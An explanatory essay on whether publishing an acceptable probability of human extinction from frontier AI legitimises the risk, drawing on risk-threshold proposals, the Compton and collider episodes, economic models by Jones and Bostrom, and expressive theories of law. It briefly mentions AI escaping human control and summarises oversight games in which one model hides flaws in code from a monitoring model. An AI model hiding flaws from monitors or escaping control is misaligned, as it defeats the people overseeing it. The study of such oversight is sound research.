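# Does publishing an acceptable probability of human extinction legitimise the risk?

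## What does the objection say, and what is a numeric tolerance?

Regulators of dangerous industries often set a limit on how likely a serious accident may be. In American aviation, a failure that would stop an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should occur less than once in a billion flight hours. AI has no such limit, although some people who build and study the most capable systems, usually called frontier AI, think those systems could kill very large numbers of people. Somebody might use one to make a biological weapon, or a system might escape human control, and in the worst case nobody would survive. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) collected the limits used in aviation, shipping, spaceflight and other industries. They argued that AI developers should start experimenting with limits of their own, but that regulators have more legitimacy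 to set them.

Extending this idea to human extinction invites the objection that publishing the number does damage in itself, even if the risk can be measured. A developer that announces a limit of one in a million seems to be telling the public that a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone is fine. That may make it easier for the developer to go ahead, and it gives everyone a starting point for negotiating a higher limit. Supporters of published limits reply that developers are already running some risk, whether or not they put a figure on it.

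### What a numeric tolerance is, and what it is not

A numeric tolerance is a stated limit on the probability of a given harm that an organisation or regulator will allow. Koessler and colleagues call it a risk threshold; other writers prefer "risk tolerance", "risk limit" or "tolerability limit". People easily confuse it with other statements about AI and disaster, so it helps to have an invented example of each:

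- Numeric tolerance: "We will not run more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of human extinction."
- Risk estimate: "There is a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100."
- Harm definition: "An event is catastrophic if it kills more than 50 people."
- Capability threshold: "Once a model can plan and carry out a cyberattack by itself, we will restrict access to it."

A risk estimate is a statement of how likely a harm is. When the harm is extinction or something comparable, people in the field informally call their estimate their p(doom). Two people can share a p(doom) of 5% while one wants to ban the technology and the other wants to build it faster. An estimate doesn't need to be a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible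 loss of control in the very near term. His warning leaves open how much risk he would allow. A tolerance has no effect until someone compares an estimate with it.

Harm definitions cause more confusion because they come from companies and contain numbers. The Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI (2026) published in May defines a systemic risk as one that could cause more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. Elsewhere, OpenAI defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These figures set how bad an event must be to meet each definition, not how many deaths OpenAI is willing to cause. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025)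 point out that the probability of severe harm OpenAI would accept remains unclear.

A capability threshold is a level of AI ability at which a developer promises extra safeguards. It doesn't specify a probability of harm, though here too the wording can suggest a numeric tolerance. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, offers companies a template that defines the "unacceptable systemic risk tier" for cyber offence by a model's ability to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks autonomously.

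Limits on test scores are the hardest cases. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, describes a framework under which the developer must keep its model's answer rate below 1 in 20 on restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on a benchmark called MASK. These are numeric limits on frequencies, but the event they limit is a bad answer in a test. They do not establish how many deaths would follow from a model that gives such answers 4% of the time.

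### What a tolerance has to specify

A usable tolerance needs an event, a probability, a period and a body that sets it. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos et al., 2025) gives the example of at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. This example includes the event, probability and period, but not who sets the limit or whom it applies to.

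Defining the event that the limit applies to is harder than one might expect. Koessler and colleagues note that whoever sets the limit must decide which causes count (only the system's direct effects, or knock-on effects too) and whether the limit covers the total risk or only the increase that AI brings. They also ask which geographic area the limit covers, but extinction is global by definition. The limit must still specify whose risk it covers. If a regulator allows each of ten developers a one-in-a-million chance of causing extinction each year, and their risks are separate, it has allowed the industry as a whole about ten in a million a year.

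A numeric tolerance is incomplete unless it gives a period as well as a probability. A chance of one in a million per year, held constant for a century, adds up to about one in ten thousand. Aviation measures risk per flight hour, and nuclear power measures it per reactor-year. For AI, Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but they add that a plot to build a biological weapon could take several years and so fall outside that period.

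Most writers on the subject think governments should set the tolerance. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have more legitimacy and better incentives than companies, because most of the people who bear the risk are outside the company. Campos and colleagues agree in principle, but would have developers state their own tolerances until a regulator does. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set the thresholds. Who sets the tolerance matters to the objection, because a company that announces how much risk it will impose on strangers is doing something rather different from a legislature that announces how much it will let companies impose.

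### One in a million, worked through

Take a limit of one in a million per year on human extinction, and a world population of about 8.2 billion. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of deaths when the risk sits exactly at the limit:

0.000001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200 deaths a year

"Expected" here means the average over a very large number of imaginary years, all with the same level of risk. No single year would look like that average, because nobody would die from this cause in 999,999 years out of a million and everybody would die in the remaining one.

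Whether such a limit looks strict depends on the comparison. For any one person, it amounts to a one-in-a-million chance of dying from this cause each year, and Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use the same figure as their limit on individual risk. But regulators usually set a separate limit for accidents that kill many people together, and compared with those limits, the one in the example looks much less strict. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite range from one in a million per year to one in a hundred billion per year. The most lenient of these allows the same probability as the example, but extinction would kill about eight million times as many people.

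Some rules also tighten faster than the death toll grows. The Dutch nuclear limit falls with the square of the number of deaths. Applied to 8.2 billion deaths, which its makers surely never intended, it would allow a yearly probability of about 1.5 in 10²³. The figure of 8,200 also counts only people alive at the time. Koessler and colleagues list the value of future generations among the moral judgements involved in choosing a limit, and for extinction that judgement could outweigh everything else in the calculation.

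### Why anyone wants such a number

AI companies already have thresholds. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 of them promised to set out the points at which severe risks from their models would become intolerable. The agreed text let them define those points by capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways. Companies have mostly chosen capabilities, understandably, because a developer can test whether a model finds flaws in software but must rely on modelling and expert judgement to estimate the probability that the model will lead to mass death.

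Koessler and colleagues accept all this, but a capability is only a proxy for risk. A company that promises new safeguards at some level of capability may have picked a level where the danger is already too great, or one where it is negligible. The company cannot tell which until it decides how much risk is too much.

They give five reasons for stating a tolerance. A tolerance directly concerns harm to society. It helps a developer divide its safety effort sensibly, because a common unit such as expected deaths covers both cyberattacks and pandemics. It ties estimates to decisions, so that nobody can commission an alarming estimate and then ignore it. It leaves developers free to find better safeguards, since it fixes the result and not the method. Finally, stating it in advance matters because a company that learns its new model carries a 0.1% risk, and only then asks whether that is acceptable,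 has a strong incentive to answer yes.

Their recommendation is fairly modest, though. They say a tolerance should help developers set their capability thresholds, which developers would still mostly rely on day to day. For now, they think the tolerance should inform decisions without determining them.

Koessler and colleagues also summarise the case against setting a limit. Nobody can yet estimate these risks reliably. AI is a general-purpose technology, so developers cannot foresee everything people will do with it or fairly be held responsible for all of it. A limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, and choosing its level involves hard moral trade-offs. The paper never states the objection that a published limit legitimises the risk beneath it. Koessler and colleagues come closest when they discuss the moral trade-offs and observe that companies already make these choices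 "implicitly" whenever they develop or deploy a model. That observation is the beginning of a reply to the objection.

Since then the proposal has gained advocates, but hardly anyone has adopted it. In 2025, Stelling and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies and found that none stated a tolerance as a combination of probability and severity or documented a process for choosing one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers still rely mainly on capability thresholds, which show that a harm is possible but often don't account for how likely it is. The paper lists tying acceptance criteria to actual harms as an unsolved problem, but it also warns that risk scores can hide uncertainty and look more precise than they are.

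Developers still face calls for numbers. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) recommends that Anthropic, a leading developer, replace its qualitative thresholds with "quantitative and risk-tied ones". *Upper bounds on tolerable risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the case more bluntly. It lists probability limits for buildings, bridges, car parts and aircraft, and concludes that people gambling with everyone's lives should accept far less risk than engineers accept of a skyscraper collapsing. Such advocates want a number in order to show how far current practice falls short of it.

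### The three claims and the reply

The endorsement claim is that publishing a numeric tolerance expresses approval of the risk below it. On this view, a government that writes "no more than one in a million" into a rule not only forbids higher risks but also declares a risk of one in a million acceptable. Some of the field's vocabulary encourages that reading. For example, Campos and colleagues describe a tolerance as a "budget" of risk that developers may "spend".

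The licence claim is that publishing a tolerance makes the public and officials more willing to let developers proceed. Developers would gain social licence, which is informal public acceptance of an activity, as distinct from legal permission. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related objection that AI technologists are setting risk tolerances that should be decided through democratic deliberation.

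The drift claim is that a published tolerance anchors debate, so the limit rises over time. Anchoring means that a number people have already seen influences their later numerical judgements. Another LessWrong post, *On extinction risk over time and AI*, makes a similar but informal argument about accepting risk rather than publishing a limit. It argues that people who accept an extinction risk once, for a good enough reason, can be persuaded to do so again, and that the limit keeps rising until extinction is nearly certain.

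The silence reply is that running a risk without stating a limit normalises it at least as much as stating one. Stelling and colleagues give part of the reasoning. They argue that a company with no stated tolerance still has one, implicit in its choice of safeguards, but outsiders can hardly examine it. Stating the tolerance makes any later weakening visible. Ziosi and colleagues add that when developers measure risk only against a shifting baseline, such as a competitor's latest model, the total risk can rise unnoticed.

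The endorsement claim is about meaning, while the licence and drift claims are predictions, so they need different kinds of support. A survey can measure how people read a published limit, but it can't settle whether setting a limit amounts to approving of everything beneath it, because that depends on what approval is. If the licence claim is right, people who have seen a tolerance should be more willing to let development continue than people who have not. If the drift claim is right, other people's figures should move towards a published one, and limits in older industries should tend to rise. Either prediction could fail even if the endorsement claim were true, since people who read a limit as approval might be angry about it.

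The silence reply is partly a claim that carrying on without a word counts as accepting the risk. It is also a prediction about how the effects of publishing a number compare with those of silence. Evidence that published limits make people more tolerant of a hazard would not refute it unless that evidence also showed how tolerant people become when they live with the hazard and never hear a number.

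## Who has put a number on an acceptable chance of human extinction?

Few people have said how much extinction risk they would accept. The best-known figures come from the Manhattan Project, a dispute over particle colliders and recent arguments about AI. Some people gave a figure to permit a risk and others to condemn one, which matters to the claim that publishing a figure endorses the risk.

### Arthur Compton and the atmosphere

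In 1942, while American physicists were planning the first atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of the explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so the reaction might have spread through the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question to his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton.

Compton's limit appeared in print in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with him in a Sunday supplement, *The American Weekly*. AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above "approximately three in one million". She wrote that the the calculated chance was slightly lower and that the project continued.

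Buck's own wording supports a figure of three in a million, but later writers have garbled it. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* and The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) both give one in three million, which is nine times stricter. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) calls the story apocryphal and gives three in 100,000, which is ten times looser.

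It is harder to settle whether Compton said it. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, insisted that the explosion could not have ignited the air, so there was no probability to calculate. In the 1970s he wrote that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. He told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen the calculations and was still "spooked" when he gave the interview. Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, adds in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003) that the Los Alamos report on the question contains no estimate of the risk and no basis for deriving one. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure in 2000, Bethe replied through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". That fits poorly with Bethe's earlier claim that Buck misunderstood Compton, because if Compton invented the figure, Buck may have reported him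 correctly.

Kent thinks Compton probably did make the remark, because Compton never corrected an article that portrayed him as gambling with all of humanity. AI Impacts points out that he had time to correct it, since he lived for three more years and was still lecturing in the month before his death. Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, is more suspicious of Buck. Many of her quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and Ball wonders how much of the interview took place.

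Bethe was right about the physics. *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975) describes how the Livermore weapons laboratory reran the problem with deliberately exaggerated reaction rates and a 375-megaton explosion. The reactions in the air died out after adding less than 2.5% to the bomb's energy. This corrects the risk estimate but doesn't show how much risk Compton would accept. If Buck's account is accurate, Compton was willing to run a risk of just under three in a million, or about 7,000 expected deaths among the 2.3 billion people alive in 1945. He told Buck in the same interview that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind, so he presumably thought of three in a million as close to no risk.

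The story is weak evidence on whether publishing a limit makes people readier to accept a hazard. Compton's colleagues worked in secret, and the public learned of his limit 14 years after the test. Kent notes that no controversy followed in 1959. A controversy did follow in 1975, when the physicist H. C. Dudley retold the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but the replies from Bethe and Livermore dealt with whether the air could burn.

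### The collider physicists

A published figure came closer to getting a hazard accepted in 1999, when press reports raised the possibility that a new particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York could destroy the planet. The scenario that physicists examined most closely involved "strangelets", hypothetical particles that would convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. Two groups of physicists reasoned that cosmic rays have been producing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. From this they calculated upper bounds on the risk over the collider's ten-year life.

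Dar and colleagues put the risk at no more than two in 100 million, which they called "a safe and stringent upper bound". Busza and colleagues gave several bounds that depended on their assumptions, and at first wrote that even one of about one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". Neither group had set out to say how much risk was acceptable. A bound is only a kind of risk estimate, but calling it comfortable implies a view of how much risk is allowed. After Kent criticised them, Busza and colleagues removed the reassuring words and said they were not trying to decide what limit was acceptable. They maintained that their theoretical arguments ruled out a disaster anyway. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had authorised the experiments based partly on the first version, and he knew of no attempt by Brookhaven to obtain authorisation again.

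Kent's main objection was that, with six billion people alive, a two in 100 million chance of extinction is equivalent to 120 expected deaths. He argued that nobody would approve a physics experiment that was certain to kill 120 members of the public. He then asked what limit on extinction risk would be consistent with existing radiation protection rules. Counting only people already alive, and making assumptions that favoured the experimenters, he arrived at about one in 10¹⁵ per year, or one expected death every 100,000 years in a population of ten billion. AI Impacts reports that his figure falls to one in 10²² when he includes future generations.

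Kent also wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and everyone to agree on the acceptable risk well in advance. He thought policy made this way would deserve more public trust. Going ahead because a risk "appears fairly low", with no limit set beforehand, could look like public relations. People who object to publishing limits expect nearly the opposite, that a published limit would legitimise the risk.

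The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has given a far higher personal limit for AI. AI Impacts quotes him as saying that it "might be as high as" 2% if, in return, humanity learned the answers to all its greatest questions. A 2% chance of extinction amounts to about 160 million expected deaths.

### Tegmark and Russell

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, borrowed Compton's name for a different quantity. At the end of their paper, he and his co-authors Engels, Baek and Kantamneni introduce the Compton constant, the probability that humans lose control of a superintelligent AI. The name is slightly misleading because Buck's story is about a limit, whereas the Compton constant is a risk estimate. The paper doesn't specify how high it would have to be for a developer to stop.

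Most of the paper is about how one might start to measure it. Engels and colleagues had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something, such as hiding a flaw in a program, and another tries to catch it. They used the results to predict how well a weaker AI could supervise a stronger one through a chain of intermediate models. They predicted that if the strongest model were 400 points ahead on a chess-style rating of general ability, supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debating game and between 9% and 14% in the other three. They admit that the games are much simpler than real supervision.

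They also work out how the risk adds up when developers keep launching new systems. If each one carries the same chance p of a permanent loss of control, and a new one arrives every τ years, humans have an even chance of still being in control after

τ × log(½) / log(1 − p) years.

With one system a year and a 1% risk each time, that is about 69 years.

Tegmark's own estimate is much higher than 1%. He told The Guardian that he had calculated a 90% chance that a very advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. He wanted the companies to do the calculation themselves, because "it's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that if several of them agreed on a figure, it would create the political will for international safety rules.

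Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses a limit taken from nuclear power. According to *AI Safety Concerns Highlighted at New Delhi Summit*, he told the AI Impact Summit in February 2026 that the yearly risk of failure in nuclear power has to stay below one in ten million, while nobody has specified the risk from AI. He added that some engineers at leading AI laboratories privately put the chance of human extinction at 60% to 70%, compared with the 10% to 20% that people in the field tend to give in public.

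The comparison is rough because the nuclear figure is per year and the AI figures have no stated period. Nuclear limits also vary with the type of failure. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit of one in 10,000 per year for damage to a reactor's core, which is a thousand times Russell's figure. These differences don't excuse the AI companies, though. A 10% chance of extinction spread evenly over a century is about one in a thousand per year. That is still 10,000 times Russell's nuclear figure, even though a terrible reactor accident would leave nearly everybody alive.

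Russell uses his strict number, one in ten million, to condemn what governments now allow. Fortune (2026) reported that at the same summit he called letting private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" a "total dereliction of duty". He told the news agency AFP that he believes the heads of the main companies want to disarm but cannot do so unilaterally, according to NDTV. In a separate interview with NDTV, he said it might take a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl to make world leaders act.

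### Jones's trade between growth and extinction

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones puts a value on what humanity might gain by taking the risk, which neither Russell's comparison nor Kent's calculation does. He imagines a society that can run a powerful AI for as many years as it likes and then switch it off. He assumes that while the AI runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g of 10% a year, and the AI has a chance δ of killing everyone of 1% a year. After T years, consumption has multiplied by e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). The society picks the T that gives the highest expected wellbeing.

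It should run the AI for a little longer whenever the extra growth is worth more than the extra risk. To compare them, Jones needs the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. American figures imply about $250,000 for a year of life and about $40,000 for a year's consumption, so v is now about 6. The cost of a further year is δ × v, the benefit is g, and the society should therefore stop when

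v = g/δ = 10% / 1% = 10.

As people get richer, v rises from 6 towards 10, because they have more to lose by dying and less need for extra money. How quickly it rises depends on the utility function, the formula that converts consumption into wellbeing. Jones uses a standard family of these functions with a curvature parameter, γ, and the higher γ is, the faster extra consumption loses its value.

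When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, however rich people already are. Then v = 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. For v to reach 10, ln c must be 4, which makes c equal to e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth that takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.

When γ is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, however much consumption grows, and v equals 7c − 1. This means v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

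| Curvature (γ) | Consumption when the AI stops | Years of running it | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

The figures in the last column depend on the assumed yearly risk, so it would be a mistake to read them as limits. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5, which is already below today's v of 6, and the society should never switch the AI on, whichever of the three curvatures is right. The logarithmic society would therefore accept a one-in-three chance of extinction if the yearly risk were 1%, but no chance at all if it were 2%. Jones says that both yearly risks are "completely made up".

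In a second version of the model, all the risk arrives at once when society adopts the AI, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. With 10% growth, it is 35% for a curvature just above 1, 4.9% for a curvature of 2 and 1.9% for a curvature of 3. Because of the ceiling on wellbeing, even infinite consumption raises the limits for curvatures of 2 and 3 only to 7.1% and 2.6%. Under logarithmic utility, infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing and considers it a reason against using that function.

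Longer lives change the acceptable risk much more than greater wealth does, because extra years of life don't lose their value as extra consumption does. If AI also halves the death rate, so that the average lifespan rises from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29% for a curvature of 2 and 26.5% for a curvature of 3. If consumption becomes infinite, caring more about the future (a lower discount rate) reduces the acceptable risk when AI leaves death rates unchanged, but raises it above 90% when AI halves them.

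Jones doesn't offer any of these percentages as policy. His model leaves out safety research and the option of waiting until that research has reduced the risk. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would reject this, and that their view could lead to stricter cutoffs.

Such conditions are easily lost in retelling. An article from SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, explains the model's assumptions but then reports that Jones "found that people would accept a substantial chance" of AI ending humanity. His finding was about hypothetical people with logarithmic utility. In the same article, Jones attributes the result to "people with log preferences in the simple model" and calls it surprising.

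### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives further. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette, which he says Russell and others make. He prefers the analogy of a patient with severe heart disease considering a dangerous operation, since everyone now alive will die without some medical revolution, and about 170,000 people die every day.

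His simplest calculation takes two lines. Without superintelligence, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

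which is true for any x below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the same sum would give a cutoff of 33%.

The calculation also considers only the average number of years people would live. A policy that killed 97% of people at random and gave the survivors 1,400 years each would pass the same test, since 3% of 1,400 years is an average of 42 years per person. Bostrom's later models are more realistic. They include safety research that lowers the risk over time, and Bostrom uses them to work out how long to wait while people go on dying of other causes. The best delay is usually a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. If the risk is very high and research hardly reduces it, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

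Bostrom's analysis considers only the interests of people who already exist. He leaves out the future generations that extinction would prevent, although they are the main reason many philosophers think extinction is far worse than other disasters. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on an online forum, he added a note that advised readers against "fixating too much on all the specific numbers" and reminded them that a full judgement would have to include other factors.

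Some of the people who worry most about extinction were hostile to the paper. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström read it as a case for accelerating AI, a position he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Commenters on the forum expected people to quote it in support of speeding up AI, whatever its caveats. They were making a version of the licence claim about a philosopher's model rather than a regulator's limit.

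### Which of these figures endorse a risk?

Compton, Kent and Aaronson stated limits. Tegmark and Russell were making demands, and the percentages in Jones and Bostrom are outputs of models.

Compton's limit is the clearest endorsement of a risk. If Buck reported him accurately, he was prepared to go ahead at anything below three in a million, and the project did go ahead. He was also the only one of these people with authority over whether to run the risk. Aaronson's 2% endorses a risk too, although he hedges it and ties it to an extraordinary reward. The physicists who called their collider bounds safe or comfortable arguably also endorsed a risk, whether or not they thought they were setting a limit.

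Kent presents one in 10¹⁵ as the highest risk that existing radiation policy could allow, and thinks there is a respectable case for a limit many orders of magnitude smaller. His limit is different because he never says that a risk below it is acceptable. A critic who called it an endorsement would have to explain why setting a maximum means approving of any risk below it.

The charge of legitimising the risk doesn't apply to Tegmark or Russell. Tegmark wants companies to publish an estimate but names no acceptable level. Russell names one, the nuclear standard, but only to show how far the AI industry is from meeting it. A company that one day met that standard could quote him in its defence, but no company is close to meeting it on the estimates he cites.

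Jones's percentages are what a society with certain preferences would choose, and he rejects some of those preferences himself, so it would be unfair to call them his endorsement. Bostrom's 97% is just as conditional, and he doesn't claim that it settles what to do. But he describes high probabilities of catastrophe as "often worth accepting" in his abstract, and titles his table of cutoffs "Acceptable AI-risk". A critic could fairly call that an endorsement, though one made only from the standpoint of people alive today.

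## Does stating an acceptable risk express approval of it?

According to the endorsement claim, it makes little difference whether someone calls a small risk of extinction acceptable, as Compton reportedly did, or only names a maximum, as Kent did. Either way, the published limit approves of the risk beneath it. Written out as an argument, the claim has three premises:

1. A public act can express an attitude apart from its effects and from what its author intended, and some attitudes are wrong to express.
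2. Publishing a numeric tolerance for human extinction expresses the attitude that any risk below the limit is all right.
3. That is a wrong attitude to express towards the death of everyone.

If all three are true, publishing a tolerance is wrong in one respect, even if it makes no reader more willing to accept the risk. Publishing it might still be best overall, because the tolerance may do enough good to outweigh that wrong.

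### How an act can mean something nobody intended

The first premise comes from expressive theories of law, which judge laws partly by the attitudes they express. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholar Richard Pildes defend these theories in general terms in *Expressive Theories of Law* (2000). They hold that an action expresses a state of mind when it brings that state into the open for others to recognise.

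They distinguish expressing a state of mind from being caused by it. Musicians can play sad music without feeling sad. A law that denies black people the vote expresses contempt, even if none of the lawmakers feels any and all are pandering to white voters. They also distinguish expression from communication, which requires a speaker who wants the audience to get the message. A shoplifter's furtive glances express her intention to steal a purse, though she doesn't want anyone to notice.

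In their view, what an act expresses depends on a public standard. Teenagers who honk a car horn late at night may only mean to call a friend, but they express a lack of consideration for neighbours who want quiet. By the same standard, a developer could not settle what its limit expresses by insisting that it never meant to approve of the risk. Its intentions would matter, but so would everything else observers could see.

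The theory covers organisations as well as individuals. Anderson and Pildes imagine neighbours who all dislike one resident of their street but agree that their block association will ignore personal dislikes. The association can then be friendly to someone none of its members likes. A company or a regulator could also express indifference to extinction even if nobody who works there feels it.

Matthew Adler, in *Expressive theories of law* (2000), argues that such theories fail. He asks what kind of meaning a law is supposed to have, since words don't mean things in the way that dark clouds "mean" rain. According to Anderson and Pildes, his critique depends on whether expression is anything more than deliberate communication and whether a state can have attitudes at all. Adler also distinguishes the importance of a message from that of its effects. A utilitarian will agree that an official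 should say whatever satisfies the most preferences, but will value the words only for their effects.

Some expressive theorists think the message matters by itself. Adler describes how Pildes defended a Supreme Court decision against a bizarrely shaped voting district, drawn to increase black voting strength. Pildes argued that the shape alone suggested race had overridden every other consideration, and that the plaintiffs didn't have to show that anybody's vote had lost weight. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Adler also quotes, moved away from that position. If pollution permits could save billions of dollars and protect the environment equally well, he doubted it was a good objection that they "say" nature is an ordinary good with a price.

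If Adler is right, a published limit could do harm only by changing what people think or do. The licence and drift claims already cover those effects, so the endorsement claim would not be a separate objection. The dispute was never quite resolved, because Adler was attacking theories about linguistic meaning and, as he agreed in a later reply, Anderson and Pildes were largely defending something else. Someone could also accept that insults and discriminatory laws are wrong partly because of what they express, but doubt that the same reasoning applies to a figure in a safety framework.

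Anderson and Pildes explain what makes an expressed attitude wrong by comparing two reasons for not visiting one's mother in hospital. Someone who stays away to avoid infecting her shows concern, while someone who stays away to avoid an unpleasant afternoon shows callousness. The act is the same in both cases, so the fault must lie in treating unpleasantness as a good enough reason. On this theory, people can infer little about an author's attitude to a risk from a figure such as one in a million until they know what the author counts as a good enough reason for running it.

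Their theory also limits the objection. They reject the idea that people should aim to express the right attitudes whatever the consequences, because ignoring consequences is itself a way of not caring about people. If publishing a limit really would make extinction less likely, a regulator that refused to do so for fear of seeming callous would be putting its own appearance ahead of people's lives, which is hard to describe as respecting them.

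### Does a number cheapen what it measures?

Most arguments that a number can express the wrong attitude are about money. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), Steven Kelman objected to economists putting dollar values on lives and clean air so that regulators could weigh them against costs. He thought pricing a thing could lower its perceived value, just as a thermometer can change the temperature of the liquid it measures.

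Part of Kelman's explanation is that buying and selling strip away the feelings that give some things their worth. Praise that somebody has paid for is worth little, even to the buyer. A price also makes it impossible to declare that something is "not for sale", which people do to tell others that the thing is special and to settle the question for good. Kelman argued that if people constantly had to say how much they would take for their right to vote, some would start to wonder in weak moments whether it was worth so much after all. He recalled President Kennedy's promise that Americans would "pay any price" for liberty, and remarked that a promise to "pay a high price" would have rung hollow.

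A numeric tolerance differs from a price because it specifies how much risk is allowed but not what people get in return, but Kelman's argument still applies. "No risk of extinction, for any reason" is equivalent to "not for sale", and setting a limit of one in a million abandons that position. It also encourages people to ask why the limit shouldn't be two in a million, which is the worry behind the drift claim.

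Kelman knew that economists would say regulators price lives anyway. A rule that costs $1 billion and saves 100 lives "in effect" values each life at $10 million or more, so the regulator might as well admit it. He replied that officials who weigh such a rule carefully never use that figure, which somebody else works out afterwards. He would answer Koessler and colleagues' point that AI companies already choose a level of risk implicitly in the same way. A published limit is a rule for making decisions rather than a by-product of them. But this answer assumes that somebody has deliberated. A developer that has never asked how much extinction risk is too much hasn't treated human survival as priceless, and may not have thought about it at all.

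The magazine that published Kelman printed several replies in its next issue. James DeLong, in *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis* (1981), called it silly to suppose that thinking about money contaminates what people value. He wrote that he might specially value a family relationship, but long-distance rates still affected how often he phoned. The economist Robert Solow suggested that Kelman would feel better if he read "willingness to sacrifice" wherever economists write "willingness to pay". A health service that chooses between hospital beds and preventive treatment is trading lives against lives, whatever unit it uses. Solow had once written that people like to regard certain things as beyond price, but sometimes they "would prefer not to know what the price really is".

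Three economists at the Federal Trade Commission, Butters, Calfee and Ippolito, conceded that there might be something repugnant about putting a dollar value on a life. They thought regulators should do it anyway, because refusing to calculate hides opportunities to save people. Explicit trade-offs also let the public hold officials to account. Robert Nisbet questioned whether calculation is disrespectful at all. He described Indian newspaper advertisements for spouses that list degrees and cows, and argued that families calculate so carefully because they think marriage too sacred to leave to passion. He generalises broadly about India, but his point also applies to engineering, where people who calculate the chance of a reactor meltdown usually do so because they fear one.

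In December 1997, shortly after the Kyoto climate conference, the political philosopher Michael Sandel made a similar argument about pollution in *The New York Times*. The United States wanted countries to be able to trade the right to emit greenhouse gases. Sandel thought this would weaken the stigma attached to pollution, as if people could pay for permission to drop litter. Heutel and Kelleher, in *The Ethics of Pollution Pricing* (2024), quote his later statement that fines "register moral disapproval, whereas fees are simply prices". The legal scholar Dan Kahan, in a passage that Adler cites, makes the same point about crime. If the state only fines an offender, it may imply that people can commit the offence as long as they pay.

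Economists wrote to the newspaper in protest. *The Morality of Trading and Purchasing Pollution Emissions Rights* (1997), a reply in a bulletin of political psychology, defended trading as a responsible way to confront global warming. *The Morality of Market Mechanisms to Control Pollution* rejected three common objections to permits, including that pollution is inherently immoral. Sandel later partly agreed, accepting that emitting carbon dioxide is not wrong in itself, since everyone does it by breathing out, and that the wrong lies in emitting too much. His point doesn't extend to extinction, because a little carbon dioxide is harmless, while any chance of killing everyone carries some expected deaths, and halving the chance only halves them.

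Heutel and Kelleher notice that Sandel's argument, like a related one by the philosopher Robert Goodin, relies on what permits might do to later environmental policy. They suggest that paying to pollute may not be a moral failure if governments choose good targets and share the burden fairly. This brings Sandel closer to Adler, because the message is then objectionable mostly for what it leads people to do.

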